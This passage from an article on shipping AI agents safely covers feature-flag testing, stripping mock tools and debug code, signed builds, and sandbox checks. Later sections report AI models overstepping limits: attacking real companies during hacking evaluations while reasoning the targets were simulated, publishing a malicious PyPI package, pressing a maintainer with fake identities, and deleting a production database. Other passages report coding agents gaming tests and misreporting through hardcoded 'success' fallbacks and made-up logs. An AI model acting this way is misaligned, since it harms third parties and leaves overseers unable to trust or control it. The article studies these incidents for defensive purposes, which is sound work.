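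*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of LMArena's data, identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. It also found that an undisclosed policy let a few companies test many variants and release only the best. Picking the highest scorer inflates the result even if nobody customises anything. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would be about two standard errors too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that this bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. That is a fair reply for a public leaderboard, but a company that picks the best of 27 agents on its own fixed tasks gets no new votes. It should record how many versions it tried and test the winner again on fresh tasks.

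LMArena promised new rules after the Maverick entry. Its May 2025 policy allowed only publicly available models to be listed. When more than ten models had been in private testing at the same time, it also marked scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. By April 2026, the site had become Arena and had a rule to address the Maverick problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a company that wants a score for a model just before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the entry if they differ.

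The April policy also let companies choose a system prompt for Arena's tests of public models. An entry could therefore pair the right model with a prompt that no customer would use. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the rule about identical models but no longer mentions a choice of prompt.

### Covering every pair of flags

Some differences between configurations matter only in combination. Anthropic says its length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so a test of the limit alone might have found a smaller effect. But an agent with ten on/off flags has 1,024 configurations, which is too many for a team to test.

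Fortunately, a team can cover every pair of flags with far fewer. Ten flags make 45 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings: both on, both off, or either one on without the other. These six configurations include all 180 cases:

| Configuration | Flags that are on |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| D | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| E | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
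| F | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

Every flag is on in three of the five configurations from B to F, and no two flags are on in the same three. Any two sets of three out of five overlap, so any two flags are on together in at least one configuration. Because their sets differ, each flag is also on somewhere without the other. Configuration A has both off. The method becomes more efficient as flags are added, and seven configurations are enough for 15 flags, which have 32,768 possible combinations. The team should also test the configuration it plans to ship, which may not be one of A to F.

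Pairwise coverage can miss a fault that occurs only when three settings are combined. Suppose flag 1 makes the refund agent check for duplicate refunds, flag 2 makes it retry slow payments, and flag 3 makes it delete old tool results from long conversations. With flag 1 off and the other two on, the agent may delete the record of a payment that has already gone through, then retry it and refund the customer twice. None of the six configurations has flag 1 off with flags 2 and 3 on, so the team could test every pair of settings and still miss the double refund.

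Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) looked at how many settings it took to trigger known faults in medical devices, a browser, a web server and a NASA database. Many faults needed only one setting, fewer needed a pair, and fewer still needed three to six together. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker recommend testing combinations of more than two settings to catch these rarer faults, and say that better algorithms have made this practical. LogiGear Magazine shows that 13 tests can cover every combination of settings for any three of ten flags.

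Those fault counts come from ordinary software. In an agent, all the lines of a prompt reach the same model, so faults that depend on several settings at once could well be more common. Combinatorial testing also covers only the conditions that somebody has listed. A tester could have added Claude Code's idle hour as an eleventh on/off condition, but only after suspecting that idle time mattered.

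### Why one run of each configuration isn't enough

Combinatorial testing was designed for programs that fail every time the faulty combination occurs. An agent may get the same request right in one run and wrong in the next, because a model's output is usually partly random. If one of the six configurations makes the refund agent send a double refund in one run out of 20, a single run of each configuration will miss the fault 95% of the time.

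To have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure, the team needs 59 runs of the faulty configuration. It doesn't know which one is faulty, so it has to run each of the six configurations 59 times, for a total of 354 runs. Covering every combination of three flags would take 767 runs, and testing all 1,024 configurations would take more than 60,000. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the tasks include the kind of request that triggers the fault.

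Detecting a small decline takes many more runs than catching an occasional failure. Suppose a change to the prompt lowers the agent's success rate from 80% to 77%. The team would need about 2,900 independent runs with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both versions the same tasks can often reduce that number, because differences in difficulty between tasks then matter less.

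The six configurations are poorly suited to this kind of measurement. NIST (2019) explains in a tutorial that such a set guarantees only that each combination appears at least once, so some combinations get more runs than others. The set is better for finding severe faults. The tested and shipped versions need a direct comparison with many more runs.

Deleting flags saves more work than choosing configurations cleverly. If the team deleted five of its ten flags, 32 configurations would remain, and it could run each one 59 times in a total of 1,888 runs.

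## Removing mock tools, test flags and debug files before release

Comparing two manifests can reveal a test part in the agent a team plans to ship, but someone then has to remove it, and the next release could easily bring it back. It is safer to build the agent so that most test parts can't get into production.

Software engineers had this problem long before AI agents. MITRE's *CWE-489*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, covers any product released with debugging code still active. Its example is a login page that stops checking passwords when a visitor adds "debug=1" to the web address. The entry also lists real cases in a smartphone, a network hub and a Wi-Fi router. Developers often add such back doors for testing. The back doors are risky because nobody considers them when designing or testing the finished product. The refund agent's flag for skipping approval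 could become a similar back door if the agent's harness accepted the flag from outside.

MITRE recommends removing debug code before deployment. For an agent, a team can do this in seven steps.

### Keep mock tools in a separate package

The team puts its mock tools in their own package and installs that package only on test machines. The evaluation harness gives the agent's main program mock tools, and the production start-up script gives it real ones, so the program itself never chooses between them. If an engineer accidentally imports a mock into production code, the build should fail because the package isn't there.

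This costs little in a new agent. In an older one, somebody may have to rewrite every place where the code creates a tool.

In some languages, the failure may not appear until after release. Python, for example, looks for a package only when it runs the line that imports it. If that line is inside a rarely used function, the build may succeed and the error may appear weeks later, while the agent is processing a customer's refund. A script that checks every import in the source code, including those inside functions, can catch this before release.

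A separate package also doesn't prevent an engineer from writing a mock directly into a production file. It doesn't help either if the agent reaches its tools over a network and the address still points to a mock server.

Searching for suspicious names can find some leftover scaffolding. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched test files for names containing words such as "mock", "fake", "stub" and "dummy". They checked 100 code changes that the search had classed as adding mocks, and 94 did. The same search would probably raise more false alarms in production code, where a shop might have a legitimate filter for fake reviews. It would also miss a mock with an ordinary name, such as issue_refund.

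### Remove test branches when building

Some test behaviour is hard to move into a separate package because it is a branch in ordinary code. For example, the refund agent's approval step might approve every refund if TEST_MODE is on and ask an employee otherwise.

If TEST_MODE is a feature flag, both the test and production branches ship and a setting picks one, so a wrong setting in production can skip approval. Making TEST_MODE a build-time constant prevents this. The build tool replaces the constant with "false" and removes the test branch, which can never run, so the finished program doesn't contain the code for skipping approval.

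The main drawback is that the team ships a slightly different program from the one it tested. It has to repeat its important tests on the production build, using test credentials instead of test-only branches in the code. Engineers also can't turn on test mode in production to investigate a fault, which may slow them down during an incident. The team should keep killswitches, which it needs in production.

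A build tool can remove test branches only if it knows the value of TEST_MODE at build time. If the server reads the value from a settings file at start-up, both branches will stay in the program without a warning. One way to catch this is to put an unusual string, such as "TEST_ONLY_7Q", in every test branch and search the finished files for it.

Most build tools also copy text files unchanged, so they won't remove "No real money moves" from a prompt. The team needs to search the final prompt separately. MITRE rates automated code analysis as highly effective against active debug code, but says the analysis finds only some instances.

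### List the files that may ship

A team can control which files go into a release by listing either the files to exclude or the files to include. Listing the files to include is safer, as a mistake at Anthropic shows.

On 31 March 2026, security researcher Chaofan Shou found a source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code. A source map is a debugging file that links the compressed code in a release to the readable code engineers wrote. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, this one pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that anyone could download. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the archive held nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. People copied it to GitHub within hours.

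Anthropic confirmed to Fortune (2026) that a Claude Code release had included "some internal source code". It blamed human error in packaging, not a security breach, and said the release hadn't exposed sensitive customer data or credentials. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports, citing an Anthropic spokesperson, that the code contained dozens of flags for features that seemed fully built but hadn't shipped.

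Outsiders who read the code interpreted KAIROS as an agent that works in the background and organises its memory while the user is away, ULTRAPLAN as a way to send complex planning to the cloud, and BUDDY as a virtual pet. They may be right about what the code could do, but code behind a flag doesn't show whether Anthropic intended to release it.

The mistake disclosed code but did not cause test behaviour to run for customers. Commenters disagreed about how much it mattered. One whom InfoQ quotes pointed out that anyone determined enough could already read the compressed code in the product. The archive was much easier to follow, though, because it had the original names and comments. Another thought the leak would help attackers get around Claude Code's defences against malicious instructions.

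According to InfoQ, the software that Anthropic used to run Claude Code generates source maps unless somebody turns them off. A list of files to exclude from the release would have kept them out only if somebody had thought to put source maps on it. If engineers instead list the files to include, any file that nobody has considered is left out. They then have to add every new file the product needs, but if they forget one, the product will usually break the first time someone tests the installation.

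An inclusion list can still be too broad. A list that includes everything in the output folder would include a source map if the build tool put one there. The team should inspect the finished package before release. npm, the registry where Anthropic publishes Claude Code, has a dry-run command that shows what a release would contain. The team should also keep its source archives private, so that a stray source map doesn't lead to a public download of the source.

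Axios counts this as Anthropic's second leak of Claude Code's source in just over a year, while InfoQ says it was reportedly the third error of this kind. Withdrawing the earlier packages hadn't prevented another leak, which is a good reason to have a script check every release.

### Give every flag an owner and an expiry date

Some flags have to ship, such as those for features the team is still rolling out. Each needs an owner and a removal date, which Knight Capital's reused flag seems to have lacked.

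The delivery company DoorDash has more than 56,000 feature flags and creates about 2,300 new ones a month. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes how the company finds flags it no longer needs. A daily job looks for flags that nobody has changed for 90 days but that are still referenced in the code. It skips retired flags and those on an exclusion list, then opens a ticket for the creator of each remaining flag. In May 2026, DoorDash had 1,659 of these stale flags. It estimates that removing one by hand takes an hour or two, so clearing the backlog that way would take roughly 1,700 to 3,300 hours.

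A 90-day staleness rule could easily miss an agent's test flags. If testers switch skip_approval on and off every week, the flag will never look stale, however long it has been in the code. Test flags therefore need fixed expiry dates.

When a flag expires, builds should fail until its owner removes it. The flag shouldn't switch itself off in production, because that would change the live agent without a release. But a failed build can hold up an urgent repair, so the owner needs a way to extend the date. The most likely problem is that a busy owner will keep extending it. Owners also leave, so it's safer to assign each flag to a team as well as a person.

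Removing a flag can be dangerous if the engineer keeps the wrong branch. Suppose skip_approval is on by default in the refund agent's code, for the testers' convenience, and a production setting turns it off. A clean-up tool that read only the code would keep the branch that skips approval and delete the approval step.

DoorDash's clean-up tool, which uses several AI agents, avoids this by looking up the live value and asking an engineer to confirm it. In a trial on 50 flags, engineers accepted 31 removals as written and 14 after minor revisions. They finished the other five themselves because the agents had missed some of the code to delete. Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from any of the removals. Each flag took an average of 13.8 minutes and cost an average of $4.79, so clearing the whole backlog would cost about $8,000 in model fees, plus the engineers' time. The trial covered only one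 company and one programming language, but it suggests that lack of time is becoming less of a reason to keep old flags.

### Delete old prompts as well as old code

xAI blamed retired prompt text for Grok's antisemitic and pro-Nazi replies in July 2025, when deprecated instructions were live for 16 hours. According to its statement, which Engadget quotes at length, the trouble began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. An update to code that fed into the Grok account on X added old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and experimented with the prompt to find the cause. It blamed three instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that these instructions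 made Grok echo extremist posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

This may not be the whole explanation. Engadget reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting, which is hard to explain as an echo of users' posts. In an earlier post, Elon Musk said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and didn't mention old instructions. He had also promoted an update to Grok a few days before the incident, so the restored text may not have been the only recent change. The evidence for the three instructions comes from xAI's own experiments. xAI promised to publish Grok's new prompt, but outsiders would also need the old setup to repeat those experiments.

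Even if xAI's account is incomplete, it describes a realistic way for a prompt to go wrong. None of the three instructions mentions extremism, and a reviewer might consider each one reasonable for a social media chatbot. Programming tools can warn engineers about deprecated functions, but a model receives old and new instructions together as ordinary text, usually with nothing to mark the outdated ones.

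The team should delete retired prompts from every file that the harness can read. The team loses almost nothing by doing this, because the version history keeps a copy. An update could restore an old file, so the release script should also check that the final prompt's hash matches the one in the release manifest.

### Sign the finished build

After the build system produces the agent's files, it can sign them with a secret key. Production servers then check the signature and refuse to run anything without a valid one. The signed record should include the source code version and the release manifest, so that engineers can trace a running agent back to what went into it.

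Signature checks catch files that didn't come through the approved process, such as a test build that an engineer copied to a production server by hand or a malicious package that an attacker substituted for a genuine one. On the day of the Claude Code leak, somebody published malicious versions of axios, a package that Claude Code depends on. InfoQ reports that they were available for about three hours and contained a program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. A signature check could have rejected them if the attacker didn't have access to the signing key or the approved build system.

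The team has to protect the signing key. Engineers also can't edit a file directly on a server in an emergency, because the edit would invalidate the signature, so even a one-line repair requires a new build.

A valid signature shows where a build came from, but not whether its contents are right. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code was a genuine Anthropic release, so a signature check would have accepted it even though it contained a source map. If the build system downloads a malicious package and builds it into the agent, it will sign that build too. Engineers can reduce this risk by pinning every package to an exact version and reviewing each change.

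Test builds need a different signing key from production builds, because a production server will accept either build if both are signed with the same key. Signing covers prompts or settings that the agent downloads after it starts only if the team signs those separately.

### Refuse to start with test parts

The last step runs on the production server. A short program inspects the agent's tools, credentials, flags and final prompt before the agent accepts any requests. If the program finds a mock tool or a test payment key, the agent doesn't start.

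This check catches mistakes made after the build, such as an administrator giving a production server the test key, but a false alarm can stop the agent from working. The team can limit the disruption by keeping the old version running until the new one passes the check.

If the check for leftover test tools, flags and files runs only when a setting called ENVIRONMENT is "production", it will never run on a new server where somebody forgot that setting. It's safer to treat every server as production unless it is explicitly allowed to run tests.

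Error handling can also defeat the check. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) describes a scanner that finds code that hides failures, and one of its 15 checks looks for programs that catch an error during start-up and carry on anyway. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar fault in a personal-assistant agent. One component couldn't find a file it needed, so it switched to an unfiltered mode and stayed there for five days. It recorded the switch in a log that nobody read. The automated tests passed throughout because they relied on the same wrong file location. If the component had failed to start, somebody would probably have noticed on the first day.

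Wu also found 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months. They seemed to work because they never reported a problem. Wu's solution was to break the system on purpose and confirm that each check detected the fault. For the refund agent, an engineer would add a mock tool to a production build on an isolated machine and confirm that the agent did not start.

The check should run again whenever someone changes a flag, a tool or a credential, because an agent may run for weeks between restarts. It should also compare each tool with a list of approved production tools, because a search for "mock" labels would miss any mock that wasn't labelled.

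### How often does AI-written code hide failures?

A mock can also reach production as a fallback, code that runs when the normal method fails. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, found an example while building more than 15 applications with AI coding tools. In a journal app, the coding agent had used a placeholder instead of a real key for an AI service. The request for a summary failed, so the app showed a hardcoded reply beginning "Today was a good day", whatever the user had written. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) reports that agents repeatedly suppressed errors to keep an application running.

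Parris suggests that training may encourage this, because people rating a model's code are likely to prefer a program that finishes to one that crashes. That is plausible, but Parris hasn't yet tested it by comparing models before and after such training.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 don't give a reliable figure for how often coding agents leave mock data or silent fallbacks in finished software. The closest evidence is probably Parris's comparison of 955 files attributed to AI with 955 by people. Parris's own scanner, which also flags some harmless code, found 263 cases of suppressed errors in the AI files and 185 in the others. The counts for scattered fallbacks were nearly the same, with 33 in the AI files and 35 in the others.

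Other studies measure something slightly different:

- **Mocks in tests.** Hora and Robbes found that 36% of coding agents' changes to test files added mocks, compared with 26% of other changes. But test files are where mocks belong.
- **Reported incidents.** Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures in public reports about AI coding tools. In 53 of them, the agent had made up evidence such as logs or data. People can report only what they notice, so silent fallbacks are probably underrepresented.
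- **Effects on later work.** Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, had agents build on code by people and by other agents. They focused on tasks where only one of the two versions led to success. If the agent-written code had changed how the program checked inputs or handled errors, including by adding a silent fallback, the odds that the human version was the successful one were 1.83 times as high. This suggests that such changes do harm, but the tasks came from benchmarks.
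- **Leftover debugging code.** Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found more hardcoded debugging in AI-generated code than in human code, but they tested models that are now old.

A good figure for one coding agent might not apply to another. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that, on several measures, code quality differed more between agents than between agents and people, so a team that uses a coding agent has to check its own code.

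### A refund tool that hides a failure

Suppose a coding agent writes the refund tool on a machine that can't reach the payment company. The payment call keeps failing, so the coding agent adds a fallback that lets the tests finish:

```
function issue_refund(order, amount):
    try:
        return payments.refund(order, amount)
    on any error:
        return "success"
```

The payment service usually works in production, so a trial refund goes through, and the manifest correctly shows that issue_refund calls the payment company. But if the service goes down for an hour, the agent will tell about 83 customers that their money is on its way when it isn't, assuming the shop's 2,000 daily refunds are spread evenly.

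None of the seven steps would catch this fallback. It doesn't import a mock or depend on a test flag, and it is in a file that has to ship. The build's signature is valid, and the start-up check finds a real tool with a live key. The build would have failed if the fallback had called a mock from the separate test package, but the coding agent wrote "success" directly into the fallback code.

A safer version reports success only when the payment company confirms it:

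```
function issue_refund(claim, amount):
    try:
        result = payments.refund(claim.order, amount, key = claim.id)
    on refusal:
        return "FAILED: no money moved"
    on any other error:
        send_to_staff(claim)
        return "UNKNOWN: do not promise a refund"
```

    if result.status is "succeeded":
        return "SUCCESS", result.refund_id
    send_to_staff(claim)
    return "UNKNOWN: do not promise a refund"
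```

The tool needs an "unknown" result because an error doesn't always mean the refund failed. The payment company may have sent the money before the connection broke. If an employee retries with the same key, a payment company that supports such keys can recognise the repeated request and avoid paying twice.

The model might still promise the customer a refund after receiving "UNKNOWN". *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents with tool results that looked plausible but were wrong. Even with a warning attached to the result, 70.1% of answers were wrong. Telling the agents they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, and having the harness withhold the suspect result reduced it to 1.7%. A failed refund is a different problem from bad data, so these percentages may not carry over. But the shop can use the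 same idea by having the harness send a fixed message, such as "We're checking your refund", whenever the result is unknown.

The harness should also keep raw error messages away from the model. In the system Wu studied, an error page got into stored data, and a model turned it into an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the user received as a routine update.

The safer tool makes more work for employees, who would have about 83 claims to check after an hour's outage. Before each release, an engineer should block the payment service in the test environment and request a refund. The customer should get the holding message, and the claim should appear in the employees' queue.

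## Checking that a sandbox matches what the agent is told

When an engineer blocks the payment service and asks the refund agent for a refund, the test is safe only if the test environment is cut off from the live shop. Testers often tell the agent that it is isolated, with a prompt line such as "You have no internet access". If the isolation has failed, the agent can reach real systems after being told that it can't.

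This happened in several tests of hacking skill in 2026, and AI agents broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag.

### What Anthropic disclosed in July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents, across six runs in total, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

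Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, built the environments for all six runs. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Claude only had to use this existing connection, whereas OpenAI's models had to break their isolation. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the connection until the review.

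The three incidents involved three models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, was the model in four of the six runs. It couldn't find the flag on its assigned target, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It broke in and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually wrote that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

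Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the authorities vouching for its secure connections, which were genuine, and because it took the systems' date of 2026 as proof of staging. After that, it fitted new evidence to the same conclusion, taking the automated scanners that installed the package for scripted actors. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

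The third was an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It lost its assigned target partway through the run and went looking for it. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It mistook a stranger's machine for another competitor's target and broke in. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

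In July, Anthropic thought this pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warned that three isolated incidents weren't a controlled comparison. Its later experiments supported that caution.

### What would have stopped the models?

For its September assessment, Anthropic replayed the transcripts from points shortly before or during the harmful actions, changed what the model could see, and counted how often the model still went ahead with those actions.

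| Model | What Anthropic added | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Acted against the company in 69% of replays | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the company's system refusing access | 69% | 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Strong hints that the internet was real | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% | About 45% |
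| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope just before its next action | Stopped in 0% | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 0% | Stopped in 40% |
| Research model | Permission to end an impossible task without penalty | Carried on in the original run | Gave up every time, within four turns of losing its target |

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence made no difference. It assumed it had permission, and mostly held back when Anthropic made clear that it didn't.

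Mythos 5 is more worrying because the hints didn't make it stop more often, even though they raised the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It dropped its original plan every time only when told outright that the machine was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system, so a more realistic warning in the middle of the task might not have helped much.

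The research model may have stopped by luck. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have needed about 120 actions to reach an even chance. Anthropic points out that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model could have gone on indefinitely.

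Each replay starts with a transcript already full of the model's earlier decisions, and other models graded most of the results, so Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the absolute percentages. The large differences in the table are therefore more useful than exact figures such as the 5.5%.

### A fourth incident, and why nobody noticed

Anthropic's July review had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to end the task seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

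This model never described its surroundings as a simulation. It mostly wrote as if the machines it attacked were part of the exercise, and never checked whether it had permission. A model can therefore make the same mistake without believing that the internet it sees is fake, if it assumes that whatever it can reach is part of its task.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. It found no other incident of similar or greater severity.

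The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for roughly three months. The office also argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident strengthens the complaint because it went unnoticed for about seven months.

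The way Anthropic reviewed its tests helps explain the delay. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones. An open network connection is much easier to find because it's there whether or not a model misuses it.

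Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers have received employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on the incidents as of early December 2026.

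### One cause or several?

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a smaller count, tracing the matter to a single evaluation scenario. It says the disclosures after 30 July concern the same underlying issue and aren't materially separate incidents.

The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee access a company's production database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. They normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but this time they missed a little-known domain. The instructions gave the target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the models kept to them. In a handful of runs, they targeted the real domain instead.

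Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The fourth involved a different challenge in the same environment. The two companies may be talking partly about different things, because Irregular says it is focusing mainly on the name clash, which matches the Opus 4.7 incident. But a name clash in a single scenario doesn't explain the PyPI package or the research model's intrusion, and Irregular's account doesn't resolve that disagreement.

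OpenAI (2026) also describes an incident that Irregular reported to it on 29 July. OpenAI's models, which had been told they had no internet access, attacked a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name. Irregular says the name clash affected several of its customers. Opus 4.7 also found user accounts on the real company's system that looked like leftovers from a capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic suspects other AI agents created them.

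The OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures show that models from two developers could make the same error. But they shouldn't be counted as two independent sandbox failures when estimating how often testing companies leave the internet open by accident, because both involved the same company's environments and the same badly chosen name.

Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. These rates don't measure how likely a model is to attack a stranger when the connection is open and its task has become impossible. That likelihood could be far higher, since the totals probably include many runs in which the model never faced that situation.

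### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same month, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it wanted agents to download tools and work under conditions similar to a capable human attacker's. AISI tested seven models over 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations.

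Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being vigilant.

The 19 actions shouldn't be counted as 19 separate incidents, because most came from one agent's sustained effort and some runs affected others. Wiping the sandbox between runs doesn't remove what an agent has left on the internet. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public.

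Some of AISI's prompts also mistakenly barred the agent from the network it needed for the intended solution, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 received such instructions in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven. These ten runs aren't the same set as the ten with actions against outsiders. The faulty prompts can't fully explain those actions, because AISI found that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

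AISI's prompt correctly identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems they weren't. But AISI didn't tell the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet, and it considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

In August, AISI said it couldn't be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Its October study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used simulated copies of the evaluation and didn't settle the question. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model, even when the model has written that everything is simulated.

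AISI was much quicker to notice than Anthropic. The activity began on 25 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the monitoring was general, and AISI thinks a monitor built for the evaluation could have caught the behaviour sooner.

### PocketOS and the staging volume

An agent can mistake a real system for a test one even outside a hacking exercise. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) recounts the incident, largely from posts by PocketOS's chief executive, Jer Crane.

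The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It decided to solve this by deleting a storage volume on Railway, the cloud platform PocketOS used. The volume held the production database and its backups. When asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments.

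That explanation deserves the same caution as any model's account of itself. The evidence about permissions is more solid. Techzine reports that the agent used a token that was meant for a limited function but gave it broad powers over PocketOS's Railway systems. Crane says that Railway's tokens work across all environments and that its interface let the agent delete a volume without human confirmation. If the token had worked only in staging, the agent's guess would have been correct.

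Railway agrees with part of this. Sarah Bedell, who works in marketing there, told Chandler that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions and used an old interface that lacked Railway's usual delay before deletion. Railway has since added the delay. Crane and Railway disagree more about the outcome. Crane said PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup and still had significant gaps in its data, while Bedell said Railway had restored the data. Both could be true if the restoration came after Crane's post.

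PocketOS had written instructions too. The rule the agent quoted in its apology banned destructive "git commands", meaning commands that alter a code repository's history. A storage volume on a cloud platform isn't part of a code repository, so the rule may not clearly have covered what the agent did to the volume.

Chandler describes a similar accident from March. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the training site DataTalks.Club, was building a new website on infrastructure that it shared with his live course platform. Claude Code deleted the live database while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored it within a day. Grigorev's remedies, none of which involved changing the agent, included deletion protection, more backups and daily tests of restoring them.

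### Check every statement in the prompt

All these agents worked from a description of their surroundings that was false or incomplete. A release manifest can record what the prompt contains, but a team also has to find out whether it is true. The simplest way is to go through the prompt, mark every factual statement about the environment, and write a test for each one. For a trial of the refund agent, the list might look like this:

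| Statement in the test prompt | Check before the run |
|---|---|
| "You have no internet access" | Try to reach an outside address from every machine |
| "Refunds use test money" | Confirm that the agent can find no live payment key anywhere in the environment |
| "All customers are fictional" | Confirm that no real person could receive mail at their addresses |
| "The order records are enough to settle every claim" | Have a person or a script settle each claim from the records |

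If nobody can think of a way to test a statement, it's usually better to delete the statement. Each deletion also removes a difference between the tested prompt and the one customers get.

If a line is meant to restrict the agent, the team can write it as an instruction. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas the statement would be false and would give an agent that finds a working website some reason to conclude that the website is fake.

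When two organisations run a test together, both should approve the same list. Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular ran the environment, so either could have assumed the other had closed the connection. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each challenge's setup and assumptions with its customers.

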